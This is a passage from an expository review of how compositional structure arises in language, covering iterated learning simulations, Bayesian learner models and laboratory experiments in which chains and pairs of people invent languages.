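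A learner like this doesn't need a specific preference for compositional languages, since a preference for short descriptions is useful for any kind of data. But that preference wasn't enough to create structure in Brighton's simulation, where agents heard 32 examples in a world of 64 meanings. When speakers used random strings for meanings they had no string for, the language was still almost impossible to compress after 200 generations, because the randomness kept obscuring any patterns that might have formed.

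Brighton then made speakers invent only signals that fitted the patterns they already knew, and say nothing if they couldn't find one. The description of the language shrank from about 6,000 bits to about 2,000, and soon afterwards the agents could express all 64 meanings. Kirby's early agents invented in much the same way. If they lacked one word of a sentence, they made up that word and kept the rest. Kirby defends this by noting that an English speaker who meets a new object is unlikely to invent a word for the whole sentence. That is reasonable, but it means the model has a preference for reuse built into speaking as well as learning.

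The resulting languages were less economical than they could have been. In one of them, every signal contained a meaningless *d*, left over from an early invention. The *d* persisted because every learner heard it and copied it.

#### A reason to keep meanings distinct

A language can be easy to learn without being useful. In the final grammar that Hurford prints, Ethel and Fiona have the same name. This caused no trouble because nobody in the simulation had to work out whom a sentence was about.

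Kirby showed an extreme case of this by adding a very crude way of describing the world, with two features of two values each. The agents adopted it for all 100 objects. With four words combined into two-word sentences, they could describe every object, but they had only four different messages. This language was extremely stable because it took so little data to learn.

The problem went away when Kirby placed the target among other objects and made speakers reject any description that also fitted one of them. With five objects in the context, the language with eight features replaced the crude one. So the bottleneck explains why a language becomes learnable, but something else has to keep it expressive, with different messages for different meanings, and here it was the speaker's need to distinguish the target from the other objects.

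### Learning to speak as well as understand

In some versions of the model, this pressure is contained in a technical step, where it is easy to miss. In an influential version from 2002, the learner is a neural network that receives a signal and works out its meaning. When the learner becomes the teacher, it has to produce signals for meanings, which it has not been trained to do. It therefore inverts its own mapping, a procedure called obversion. For every meaning, it calculates how likely it would be to interpret each possible signal as that meaning, then chooses the signal with the highest probability.

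This soon becomes impractical. If meanings and signals are both strings of n binary digits, there are 2^n of each, so the agent must fill a table with 2^(2n) entries. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024), in *An iterated learning model of language change*, note that the table has 65,536 entries for strings of eight digits. For strings of twenty, it has about a trillion. Children also seem unlikely to prepare for adulthood by imagining everything they might want to say and comparing every possible way of saying it.

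When Bunyan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training a network to go directly from meanings to signals without any network for understanding, the agents soon used one signal for everything. Removing obversion had removed the only thing that kept meanings distinct. Besides translating, obversion makes a speaker choose the signal that best identifies a meaning, which gives the speaker a reason to avoid signals that fit other meanings equally well.

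Bunyan and colleagues solved this by giving each agent two networks, one for speaking and one for understanding, and training them in two ways. The agent learns both skills from the teacher's examples. Between examples, it practises without the teacher's signals. It turns a meaning into a signal, interprets its own signal and adjusts both networks if it doesn't get back the original meaning. This practice amounts to a reconstruction game that the agent plays with itself. Bunyan and colleagues compare it to a child who watches something happen, imagines how to describe it and checks whether the description fits. They call the model semi-supervised because the teacher supplies the right answers for only part of the training.

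With this addition, the agents developed languages that were expressive, compositional and stable. The model also worked with strings of twenty digits, which give more than a million meanings, although the researchers had to enlarge the networks to keep such a language stable. Each learner received only 200 examples from its teacher and a separately drawn set of 600 meanings for private practice.

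Bunyan and colleagues also looked for the number of examples that produced such a language fastest. This number grew by about ten for each extra digit, while the number of meanings doubled. With eight digits, the best sample covered more than a quarter of the meanings, and with twelve it covered about a fortieth. The stability formulas suggest a pattern like this, because each extra digit adds a feature to learn but multiplies the possible combinations.

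More surprisingly, the semi-supervised agents still developed a compositional language without a bottleneck, when the teacher presented all 256 meanings. Early learners heard the whole random language but failed to master it, apparently because their private practice conflicted with a language that used the same signal for several meanings. They therefore had to generalise. This contradicts Smith and colleagues' claim that compositional language will not emerge unless examples are scarce. Difficulty in learning, like scarcity, can prevent a learner from copying a language exactly.

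### Compositionality without generations

If the requirement is that exact copying fails, a chain of generations may not be necessary either. De Beule and Bergen's agents reinforced whatever words had worked and reached a shared compositional language within a single generation. De Beule and Bergen present this as an alternative to iterated learning, which they criticise for ignoring what language is for.

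In *Cultural selection for learnability*, Brighton, Kirby and Smith deliberately leave out communication to look for an explanation of some features of language that doesn't depend on its function. De Beule and Bergen object that a learner designed to search for general rules already contains much of what the model is supposed to explain. They also think the process is too slow, since creoles and new sign languages can develop within one or two generations, whereas models of iterated learning typically take hundreds or thousands.

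The complaint about speed applies to Kirby's thousand generations for recursion, but less to Hurford's thirty rounds or Smith and colleagues' fifty generations. A simulated generation also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human years, since the experimenter decides how much each learner hears. The complaint about built-in assumptions is stronger, but it also applies to De Beule and Bergen's own model. Although they write that nothing in the agents' design favours compositionality, an agent that has a word for kissing but none for Mary keeps the word it has and invents one for Mary alone. Kirby built the same behaviour into his speakers, and Brighton's simulation failed without something similar.

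Communicative success can therefore replace the succession of generations, at least for simple languages, but these models still need a preference for reusing parts. The models of iterated learning also need some communication, because something has to stop every meaning from ending up with the same signal.

De Beule and Bergen also suggest that their agents may face a bottleneck of their own. While a community is still inventing its language, each member has heard only part of what the others say and so has to learn from an incomplete sample, as children do. Two agents that always play together on the same small set of objects soon lose even this reason to generalise, because each can eventually hear everything the other has to say.

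## Whether the world or the learner's bias shapes the language

In the simulations of iterated learning, languages tended to become compositional when learners heard few examples from a world with shared features. But those learners also had some preference for reusing parts, so the structure could have come from the world, the preference or both. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) separated these influences in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* by stating the preference as a number. Under their main assumptions, the languages learners end up speaking reflect only their preferences, not the world they talk about. If human language developed like this, a rich environment can't explain its structure.

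### Learners who follow Bayes' rule

A learner in this model has to work out which language its teacher speaks. It starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to language h before hearing anything. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability that a speaker of h would produce the data d that the learner then hears. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of the language given the data:

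P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the average probability of the data over all languages, weighted by their priors.

The prior represents the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The lower a language's prior probability, the more evidence a learner needs before adopting it. Griffiths and Kalish stress that this bias need not be innate or specific to language. Memory limits and experience outside language would both contribute to it.

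The learner must then settle on one language. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that it samples from the posterior, so it adopts a language with a posterior probability of 70 per cent 70 per cent of the time. This sounds careless, but psychologists have often found that people's choices match probabilities in this way. The learner then becomes the next teacher. The chance that a speaker of h has a pupil who ends up speaking h′ is

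P(h′ | h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d | h),

where the sum covers everything the teacher might say.

### Two languages

Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner hears a single utterance, which fits the teacher's language 90 per cent of the time and the other language the rest of the time. If the utterance fits A, the posterior probability of A is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. If it fits B, the probability of A is 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The chance that the learner adopts A is therefore

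0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.85 if the teacher speaks A, and

0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.22 if the teacher speaks B.

| Learner in the chain | Chance of A if the first teacher spoke A | Chance of A if the first teacher spoke B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85% | 22% |
| 2nd | 76% | 36% |
| 5th | 64% | 54% |
| 10th | 60% | 59% |

The chance of A settles at 60 per cent, its prior, whichever language the chain started with. At that point, about 9 per cent of learners in each generation switch from A to B and about 9 per cent switch from B to A.

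The same is true for any number of languages. Suppose that one generation's languages are already distributed according to the prior. The next generation then hears data d with probability P(d), and the share of learners who adopt h′ is

Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h′) P(h′) = P(h′).

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h′ might say add up to one. The distribution therefore stays the same from then on, and a chain reaches it from any starting point if learners can eventually get from any language to any other.

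The second step removes the world's effect on the result. The things people talk about and the features those things share affect P(d | h′), but these probabilities sum to one over all d in every world.

The number of examples doesn't change the final share either. If each learner in the two-language case hears three utterances from its teacher, pupils of A speakers switch to B 4 per cent of the time, down from 15, and pupils of B speakers switch to A 6 per cent of the time, down from 22. The chain still settles at 60 per cent A. The stability calculation for compositional languages therefore doesn't settle the matter, because how common a language becomes depends on how easily learners arrive at it as well as on how rarely they lose it. For learners who sample, these two effects always balance so that each language becomes as common as its prior probability.

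Griffiths and Kalish tested this in a tiny world of four meanings, each with two features. Learners could choose among four compositional languages and 256 holistic ones. They spoke a compositional language about half the time when those four languages together had half of the prior probability, and rarely when they had 1 per cent. The number of examples affected only how long each language lasted.

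### How culture can amplify a weak bias

Many of the earlier simulated learners did not sample a language from the posterior. Brighton's learners chose the shortest description, which Griffiths and Kalish point out is equivalent to choosing the language with the highest posterior probability. Choosing the most probable language instead of sampling produces very different results.

If utterances fit the teacher's language 90 per cent of the time, a learner who picks the most probable language chooses A after hearing an utterance that fits A, and B after one that fits B. Nine out of ten learners keep their teacher's language, whichever it is, so A and B are equally common in the long run and the bias has no effect.

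If the utterances are right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability of A after an utterance that fits B is 0.27/0.49, which is still about 0.55. The learner therefore picks A whatever it hears, so everyone from the first learner onwards speaks A.

| How the learner chooses | Utterances that are right | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 90% | 60% |
| Samples | 55% | 60% |
| Picks the most probable | 90% | 50% |
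| Picks the most probable | 55% | 100% |

Ambiguity can have a similar effect to noise. Suppose that speakers of A and B would say the same thing about a share s of the objects that come up, and that the error rate is ε. As long as ε is less than the prior of B, Griffiths and Kalish's formula for the long-run share of A is

(s + (1 − s)ε) / (s + 2(1 − s)ε).

With an error rate of 10 per cent and s at one half, 92 per cent of learners speak A. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether learners favour A by 51 to 49 or by 89 to 11. But s depends on what people talk about. If they mostly discuss things that A and B describe differently, so that s is only a tenth, the share who speak A falls to 68 per cent. So even in this model, the world affects which language learners speak when they pick the most probable one.

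*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) applied the same idea to regularity. Its languages put each of four meanings into one of four classes, much as verbs fall into classes according to how they form the past tense. A language is completely regular if all its meanings belong to one class. The learners had only a slight bias, which made any particular regular language 1.7 times as probable as any particular language with four different classes. The learners picked the most probable language, and 5 per cent of the examples contained errors.

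| | Share of languages that are completely regular | Share with four different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' prior | 2% | 8% |
| After many generations, 10 examples each | 58% | 0.08% |
| After many generations, 6 examples each | 70% | 0.03% |
| After many generations, 3 examples each | 84% | 0% |

The fewer examples learners hear, the more they rely on their bias, and each generation's choices become the evidence for the next. A bottleneck therefore matters for these learners, as in the earlier simulations. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, irregular forms survived mostly for the common meanings, as in Hurford's simulation. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

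*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) further concludes that if weak and strong biases lead to the same languages, people with the stronger bias gain nothing from it, so natural selection cannot favour the genes behind it. We also cannot infer from a universal feature of language that people have a strong innate preference for it.

Whether these conclusions apply to people depends on how people choose among languages. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people choose options in proportion to their probability, but most of it comes from tasks other than language learning. Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, give an evolutionary argument that learners instead pick the most probable language. The two-language example suggests why selection might favour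 such learners. They share their teacher's language 90 per cent of the time, while learners who sample do so 85 per cent of the time if the teacher speaks A and 78 per cent if the teacher speaks B. Learners who match their teachers more often will understand them more often. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, treat the question as open and recommend that future experiments concentrate on it.

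### What learners know about the world before they know the language

Griffiths and Kalish's proof also assumes that observing the world gives a learner no reason to prefer one language to another, so P(h | x) = P(h), where x is the objects and events the learner has observed. *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014) drops this assumption. Children see many things before they learn words for them, and they may reasonably expect the words to fit what they have seen. A child who has seen plenty of dogs and horses but nothing in between has some reason to expect separate words for them.

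In the new version, each language comes with expectations about which events are likely, P(x | h). Before hearing any utterances, the learner combines these expectations with its prior:

P(h | x) ∝ P(x | h) P(h).

It then uses the utterances to update this result, samples a language and describes a fresh set of events. If the world produces events with probability Q(x), the long-run distribution of languages is approximately

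π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x).

This is what learners would believe, on average, after seeing the world but before hearing anyone speak. If they saw nothing, it would again equal the prior.

In the two-language example, suppose that A has words for sizes and B has words for colours, and that the objects every learner sees are three times as probable under B as under A because they fall into two clear groups by colour. A learner who has seen the objects but heard no language then gives A a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4), or one third. The chain settles at one third for A instead of 60 per cent, although the learners still sample and have a bias towards A.

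The approximation requires each learner's observations to be representative, meaning they lead to roughly the same beliefs as an average sample would. Perfors and Navarro consider this a fairly weak requirement. It is least likely to hold when learners see only a few events and learn a lot from each one, because different learners would then draw different conclusions.

One might object that the world's influence is just part of the learner's prior. Perfors and Navarro reply that Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires all learners to have the same prior, which would be true only if they had all observed exactly the same things. The disagreement is still smaller than it looks, because Griffiths and Kalish allow experience from outside language to contribute to the prior. Their result therefore does not rule out a bias that people learned from the world.

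#### Squares that differ in size and colour

*Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011), an earlier version of the work, tested the prediction with people. Participants learned words for 36 squares in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In the control condition, the sizes and shades were evenly spaced. In a second condition, a gap separated the three small sizes from the three large ones. In a third, a gap separated the dark shades from the light ones.

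Each chain started with 36 random three-letter words. Each participant trained on half of the 36 squares and then named all of them, and their answers became the language for the next person. Each condition had two chains of 20 people.

The number of words soon fell sharply, and the remaining words mostly divided the squares along the gaps. The researchers compared the final languages with a perfect division by size or by colour, using a measure that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Languages for squares with a gap in size scored 0.70 for size and 0.08 for colour, while those for squares with a gap in colour scored 0.07 for size and 0.70 for colour. The control languages scored near 0 on both.

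The effect was large and consistent, although there were only two chains per condition. It doesn't confirm the model's mechanism, because people could have given squares of nearly the same size the same word just because they confused them. The experiment showed that the world affects where people draw the boundaries between words, but it didn't produce compositional languages, in which messages are built out of parts. The 2014 article reports a series of experiments with the same overall result, with "is shaped" in the title changed to "can be shaped".

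### Communication and several teachers

The models so far give people no benefit from being understood. Griffiths and Kalish show that their result also holds in a large population where each learner learns from one randomly chosen person, provided that a person's language doesn't affect their chance of being chosen. Success in communication can make speakers of some languages more likely to be chosen. If people understand B more reliably, and learners are therefore twice as likely to learn from any given speaker of B as from any given speaker of A, the share of A in the two-language example falls from 60 to 36 per cent.

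Communication also keeps meanings distinct, as it did in Kirby's simulations. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (Kirby and Tamariz, 2022) describes the same effect in Bayesian learners with a bias towards short descriptions. These learners developed compositional languages only when they had to communicate and new learners kept arriving.

The pressure to communicate also depends on which misunderstandings matter. According to *The cultural evolution of language* (Tamariz and Kirby, 2016), languages are more likely to have separate labels for things that people often need to tell apart in context. If a listener can always see which of two tools a speaker wants, using the same word for both causes no misunderstanding.

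In the master's thesis *The Complexity of a Linguistic System is Shaped by the Communicative Needs*, Nedelcu (2020) simulated Bayesian learners who could take context into account. Their languages became more systematic when speakers and listeners shared less context. Speakers also developed more structure than they needed when they were unsure what context their partner had. An unpredictable environment can therefore affect a language even if the things to talk about stay the same.

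The number of teachers also matters, as *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) discusses. We can calculate the effect for A and B. Suppose each learner hears one utterance from each of several randomly chosen people but assumes that they all speak the same language. The share of A settles at about 71 per cent with two teachers and about 90 per cent with three, although the learners sample and their prior for A is still 60 per cent. Three utterances from a single teacher would leave it at 60 per cent. When teachers disagree, the learner treats the disagreement as noise and tends to side with the majority or, if there is a tie, with its own bias. A learner who realised that its teachers might speak different languages could draw a different conclusion.

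Real populations also contain people with different biases, a case that Griffiths and Kalish's proof excludes. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021) describes work by Navarro and others in which learners with different biases took turns in the same chain. Stronger biases influenced the resulting languages more, so the languages were not simply an average of what everyone preferred.

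### The same world with different learners

The third premise of the argument from human language was that languages survive if their patterns extend to new cases. This holds only if learners are inclined to find those patterns. The world can still affect which languages survive, through the meanings learners encounter, how those meanings are structured and which mistakes are harmful, but its effect always depends on the learners' bias.

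In the earlier example, objects fall into groups by colour and the evidence favours B over A by three to one. Learners with a prior of 0.6 for A end up speaking A a third of the time. Learners with a prior of 0.9 would see the same objects but speak A three quarters of the time. Someone who observed only the second community might conclude that colour was unimportant in its world.

The prediction that artificial agents will develop languages that generalise if they face the conditions people faced may depend on the agents' biases. If these differ from ours, even a faithful copy of the human environment could produce a different kind of language. A tight bottleneck wouldn't necessarily help either, since Dowman and colleagues found that learners with no bias developed no clear preference for regular languages.

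## What laboratory experiments with people show

In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith replaced simulated learners, whose biases the modeller chooses, with people, who bring their own. Each participant learned an invented language from the previous participant's answers, so anything people forgot, confused or guessed could change the language.

### Ten learners in a row

*Complex Adaptive Systems and the Origins of Adaptive Structure* (Cornish, Tamariz and Kirby, 2009) describes experiments in which participants learned an "alien" language for 27 moving objects. The objects differed in shape (circle, square or triangle), colour (black, blue or red) and movement (bouncing, spiralling or horizontal). The first participant in a chain saw 14 of the objects with random names and then had to name all 27. A computer picked 14 of these answers at random to train the next participant,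 and the chain continued in this way for ten people. Participants didn't know about the chain and only tried to learn the language as well as they could.

The researchers expected compositional languages, as in the simulations, but in the first four chains the languages became easier to learn by losing words. The smallest had two words for all 27 objects, as Kirby (2017) reports in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. In another chain, everything that moved horizontally was called *tuge* and everything that spiralled was called *poi*. Only the bouncing objects had different names for different shapes: *tupim* for squares, *tupin* for triangles and *miniku* for circles. Later participants learned these five words without a mistake, although each saw only about half of the objects.

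Nobody designed this system. Cornish and colleagues traced the words back through the chain and found that early participants had mostly recombined pieces of older words. *Miniku*, for example, may be a blend of *miniki* and *miweniku*.

In hindsight, the ambiguity makes sense, because nobody ever had to work out which character a name meant. The same was true in Hurford's simulation, where two characters ended up with the same name.

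In four further chains, the researchers removed the ambiguity from the training by showing each participant only one object for each name. Participants couldn't tell that anything was missing, but their languages developed very differently. The random and structured names below come from the same chain, before the first learner and after the ninth.

| Triangle | Random name | Name in the *tuge* language | Structured name |
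|---|---|---|---|
| black, horizontal | kapihu | tuge | nekeki |
| black, spiralling | luki | poi | nekipilu |
| blue, horizontal | humo | tuge | lakeki |
| blue, spiralling | namola | poi | lakipilu |
| red, horizontal | lahupiki | tuge | raheki |
| red, spiralling | lumoka | poi | rahopilu |

In the structured language, the beginning of a name gives the colour and the end gives the movement. The middle should give the shape, but it is less regular, varying between *ke*, *ki*, *he* and *ho* although all these objects are triangles. The language can look more regular in a small sample. In their 2014 review, Kirby and colleagues print eight names from the tenth learner, all for black or blue objects, and these are perfectly regular.

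Removing duplicates made it impossible to pass on a language like the one with *tuge*. A learner would have seen at most five objects, each with a different name, and had no evidence that *tuge* applied to more than one of them. Unrelated names couldn't last either, because each participant saw only about half of them. As in Brighton's model, parts of names survived more easily, because 14 objects almost always include every colour, shape and movement.

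### Learning and talking

In real languages, nobody secretly deletes ambiguous words, but listeners do misunderstand them. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) therefore had participants communicate with each other instead of secretly deleting ambiguous words. Two people learned the same names for 12 pictures, which combined three shapes with four textures. They then took turns sending a name to their partner, who had to pick the right picture from several. The names that one of them used last were taught to a new pair. Over the generations, the names came to have two parts, one for the shape and one for the texture.

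In another condition, the same two people kept playing, so there was conversation but no new learners. They started with a random name for each picture, and these holistic names hardly changed. When there were new learners but no conversation, people developed ambiguous vocabularies. They developed compositional languages only when both were present. People therefore seem to respond to the same two pressures as simulated learners, to make a language learnable and to keep it expressive.

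However, the pairs who stayed had little reason to change their names for the pictures. Building names from parts would have left them with seven things to remember instead of 12, but they would have had to give up names that already worked. They also didn't need names for anything new, because the set of pictures was small and never changed. Many neural agents have been in a similar position.

### A growing set of meanings

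In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) challenged the idea that compositional languages require new generations. Groups of four people communicated in an artificial language, changing partners within the group. The set of things they had to talk about grew during the experiment. The groups developed compositional languages even though nobody joined or left.

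A growing world can have the same effect on a language as new learners, because it keeps putting experienced speakers in the position of beginners. When something new appears, nobody has memorised a name for it, and a name made from familiar parts saves the listener from having to guess. The second premise of the argument from human language, that learners acquire a language from a limited sample, should therefore cover adults as well as children, since adults can also lack examples when they meet something new.

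The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the growing set of pictures. Participants in the 2015 experiment each had one partner and a fixed set, while participants in this one each had three partners and a growing set. Having several partners can also encourage regular names, since it is hard to keep track of each person's arbitrary inventions. Separating the two effects would require testing fixed pairs with a growing set and groups of four with a fixed set.

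*How Language Adapts to the Environment* (Nölle, 2021) describes a related 2007 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien, in which pairs of people developed codes in a game that modelled the costs and benefits of communication. When a larger set of new items appeared, pairs who had developed a compositional code earned significantly more than pairs with arbitrary or less regular codes. Some of this advantage could reflect skill, since people who are good at inventing a grammar may also be good at the rest of the game. But the result fits the idea that compositionality helps when people have new things to communicate about.

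A more complex set of meanings can also give a language more than one level of structure. In *Simplifying linguistic complexity*, Saldana (2018) combined such a set with new learners and communication. Participants developed fixed rules for building words and for ordering them in sentences, which let them describe new situations with a limited vocabulary and a small grammar.

### When people can choose a holistic strategy

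If pictures differ only in shape and texture, people have little else to name. Nölle argues that such schematic pictures strongly encourage a systematic answer and offer no obvious alternative. For a 2018 study that forms part of the thesis, Nölle, Marlene Staib and colleagues drew characters that people could describe in either of two ways.

The experiment used 24 cartoon characters, each with a profession, a gender and perhaps a pet. Each character had a different combination of these, as well as a unique feature such as glasses or a necklace. Pairs of Danish students had to show each other, using only gestures, which of 14 characters was the target. For example, they could mime a female chef without a pet, or just her glasses. The researchers counted a gesture as systematic if the pair had already used it for a different character.

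The first version, with 27 pairs, showed no clear effect of an open environment. For some pairs the alternatives kept changing, but the targets always came from the same 14 characters, and most participants noticed that some characters were never the target. Over 112 rounds, the estimated probability of a systematic gesture for any given trait fell from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and the average number of gestures per round fell from 4.3 to 1.3. Describing a character fully by category takes three gestures, but two people who both remember the glasses need only one.

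In a follow-up with 40 new pairs, the targets changed too. Some pairs saw the same 16 characters throughout, while others saw targets and alternatives from a cast of 32. As the game went on, systematic gestures became more common with the larger cast than with the fixed one. The difference in trend was statistically significant, but the evidence for it was weak. The Bayes factor was about two, meaning the results were only about twice as probable if the effect was real as if it was not.

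Pairs with the larger cast also communicated each character half as often, so they had less opportunity to agree on a private sign for it. A larger cast also gives any gesture more chances to recur with a different character, and the researchers counted these recurrences. The experiment therefore provides some support for the effect of an open environment, but much less than the simulations do.

Some pairs in the follow-up could gesture only after the pictures had disappeared. Their gestures were more systematic than the other pairs', perhaps because categories are easier to remember than individual details. However, the Bayes factor was 1.16, which is almost no evidence for a difference.

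### Which features people name

The gesture study showed more clearly which features enter a language. In the first version, the researchers made either gender or pet ownership more useful for telling characters apart. For example, half of the 14 characters might be women and half men, while ten had pets and four did not. Gender would then usually distinguish between characters with the same profession. Participants marked the more useful trait with a systematic gesture about 14 per cent of the time, and the other trait about 3 per cent (Bayes factor of about eight).

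An earlier experiment by James Winters, Kirby and Smith (2015) varied what listeners had to distinguish. According to Nölle's summary, people developed holistic, fully systematic or partly ambiguous languages depending on which features were relevant in context. As in a referential game between neural agents, people need to express only what separates the target from the alternatives. If all the pictures have the same shape and differ only in some detail, each can have its own unrelated name. Speakers need a way to express both shape and detail if sometimes one matters and sometimes the other.

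Features can also drop out of a language because people pay little attention to them. Nölle cites a 2015 study in which Catriona Silvey and colleagues used the moving objects from the 2008 experiment but made some features less relevant while people were learning, and the languages tended to stop expressing those features. A feature added to an environment must therefore help people achieve something if they are to name it.

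### A world without ready-made features

In most of these experiments, the researchers had already divided the world into neat features. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*. They asked people to name triangles that a computer drew by joining three random points. About six quadrillion triangles were possible, with no natural boundaries between kinds. Each participant learned names for 48 triangles and then named 96 new ones.

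In chains of single learners, the number of words fell from 48 to six or seven after ten generations, and to just one in one chain. Most of the remaining words grouped triangles by shape and size, regardless of position or orientation. These languages resembled the ambiguous ones in the 2008 experiment, except that here people had to create the categories as well as the words.

Carr and colleagues then barred participants from using any word more than three times for the triangles that would train the next person. The languages kept more words, but the words had no detectable internal structure and remained hard to learn. The average difference between one participant's names and the next participant's fell only from 80 per cent to 66 per cent.

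Preventing ambiguity had produced structure in the 2008 experiment but did not in this one. Carr and colleagues suggest that the clearly separated colours and movements used in 2008 had made it easy to copy the structure of the world into the words. They also point out that the two restrictions were different. The 2008 researchers secretly removed duplicate names from the training, while Carr and colleagues openly told participants to use another word and still allowed three triangles to share a word.

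In the final version, 80 people worked in pairs and described triangles to each other. This time, two of the four chains developed structure inside the words. To detect it, the researchers checked whether similar words referred to triangles that other people had rated as similar. They then compared this with the result of shuffling the words among the same groups of triangles. Good categories alone couldn't produce a positive result, because shuffling the words left the categories intact.

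In one of these languages, people built nearly every word from *ba*, *da*, *fa*, *ma* and *piku*. A word containing *piku* usually meant a small or thin triangle, and the three thinnest were *pikupiku*. At the start of a word, *da* tended to mean a large, open triangle, but in second place it often meant that the triangle was on the right. All these rules had exceptions. In *pikufapiku* and *pikumapiku*, the middle syllable had no clear meaning of its own and only distinguished one kind of very thin triangle from another, much as *cran* distinguishes cranberries from other berries. One participant recalled having "vague ideas of the template for each word".

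These languages were only moderately useful. The most successful pair identified 46 of 96 triangles, where guessing would have given about 16. Their internal structure peaked by the sixth generation and then began to fade. Carr and colleagues compare this with real vocabularies, in which the meanings of words often drift away from the meanings of their parts.

The result makes a richer environment seem a less straightforward way to produce compositional languages. People can combine words for shared features only after they have agreed on what the features are. Chaabouni and colleagues' neural agents, like the participants in the 2008 study, received objects with the attributes already separated, so neither group had to agree on the features first.

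### When pointing is enough

Participants in most of these experiments had to develop words because they had no other way to communicate. Roberts, Krykoniuk and Jordan (2025) gave people an alternative in *The arena of language evolution*. Pairs had to put up a building together in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, but each player had only half of the plan and could place only half of the colours. They were not allowed to speak, but they could knock on the table and point with their characters.

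Participants could easily have created a code for the colours, such as one knock for blue and two for red. One pair agreed on exactly this in 17 seconds, but hardly any other pair did. Most pairs pointed to where a block should go and destroyed the block if its colour was wrong. Several participants had considered a code but decided it wasn't worth the effort, the same trade-off that Dafoe and colleagues illustrated with divers' signals.

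The researchers then made mistakes slower to correct for some pairs by tripling the time it took to destroy a block. They gave other pairs a larger set of meanings to convey, with eight colours instead of four. Neither change led more pairs to create symbols. Most pairs with eight colours improved their pointing instead, by laying out sample blocks to one side and pointing to the colour they wanted.

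In another task, one player ran a furnace and knew which kind of ore it needed next, while the other fetched the ore from a mine. The mine was either next to the furnace or far away.

| Task | Pairs | Tried to create symbols | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, all versions | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Furnace with distant mine | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Furnace with nearby mine | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Distance clearly made people want symbols. Roberts and colleagues had to exclude two pairs because someone announced a code in English before the game began. But the difference between four successful pairs and one is too small to show that distance also made people better at establishing symbols. Successful pairs usually needed pointing to get started, so they walked to the mine together, pointed at an ore and knocked.

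These symbols were simple names, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about how people come to combine them. It does show why counting the things in an environment overstates the need for language. That need depends on how many situations people have to communicate about and can't handle by pointing, showing or doing the job themselves. A signalling game removes these alternatives from the start, so symbols are useful however simple the environment is.

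### The languages participants already speak

Everyone in these experiments already spoke a compositional language. They may have put colours and movements into separate parts of a word because they were used to describing things that way in English or Danish.

Speaking a compositional language is not enough to make people invent another one, because people with the same background produced very different languages in different conditions. They reduced 27 names to a handful when nobody had to understand them, and kept 12 unrelated names when they stayed with one partner. In the gesture game with fixed targets, they increasingly relied on individual details. Speaking a compositional language might still be necessary, because new learners and misunderstandings may only prompt people to use a habit they already have.

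Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues addressed this possibility by simulating Bayesian learners that had no previous language but had a bias towards short descriptions, like the learners Kirby and Tamariz later described. The results closely matched those of the experiments, which shows that a general preference for simplicity can be enough to produce such results. The simulation doesn't show that the human participants relied on that preference, and its world had only four meanings, with the two features supplied in advance.

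*Systematicity but not compositionality* compared children with adults. Both groups developed similar, systematically ambiguous languages when different objects could share a name. When the experimenters prohibited this, only the adults created compositional structure. The children already spoke a compositional language, so speaking one did not guarantee that they would create another. But the adults were better at learning the languages in general and had spent more years using their own, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

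Other researchers have removed language from the task. Kirby describes an experiment in which he and Monica Tamariz passed abstract drawings along a chain of people. The drawings became simpler when participants had to redraw them from memory, but not when they could keep looking at the original. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) had people recall sequences, which gradually acquired some of the statistical patterns of language. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that structure also emerged in such chains among animals that have no language to carry over. These results make a general effect of memory more plausible. But they don't explain compositionality, because a drawing or sequence can become simpler without any of its parts acquiring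 a meaning.

People also seem to bring associations and habits from outside the experiments. In Carr and colleagues' experiments without communication, the word *kiki* for small or thin triangles appeared independently in five of eight chains. People commonly associate such sounds with pointed shapes. Nölle later had pairs describe locations in virtual reality, on a mountain slope or in a forest. When they spoke English, they were more likely to use expressions such as "uphill from you" on the slope and "to your left" in the forest. When they had to invent visual symbols, nearly all relied on left and right in both places. Nölle suggests that this may reflect their native language or the task.

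Experimenters can reduce the problem of ready-made features more easily than that of existing languages. Nölle and colleagues offered participants a holistic alternative, and Carr and colleagues let them divide up the triangles themselves. Compositional structure became harder to find in both cases, which suggests that the languages in earlier experiments were so regular partly because the stimuli were already neatly structured.

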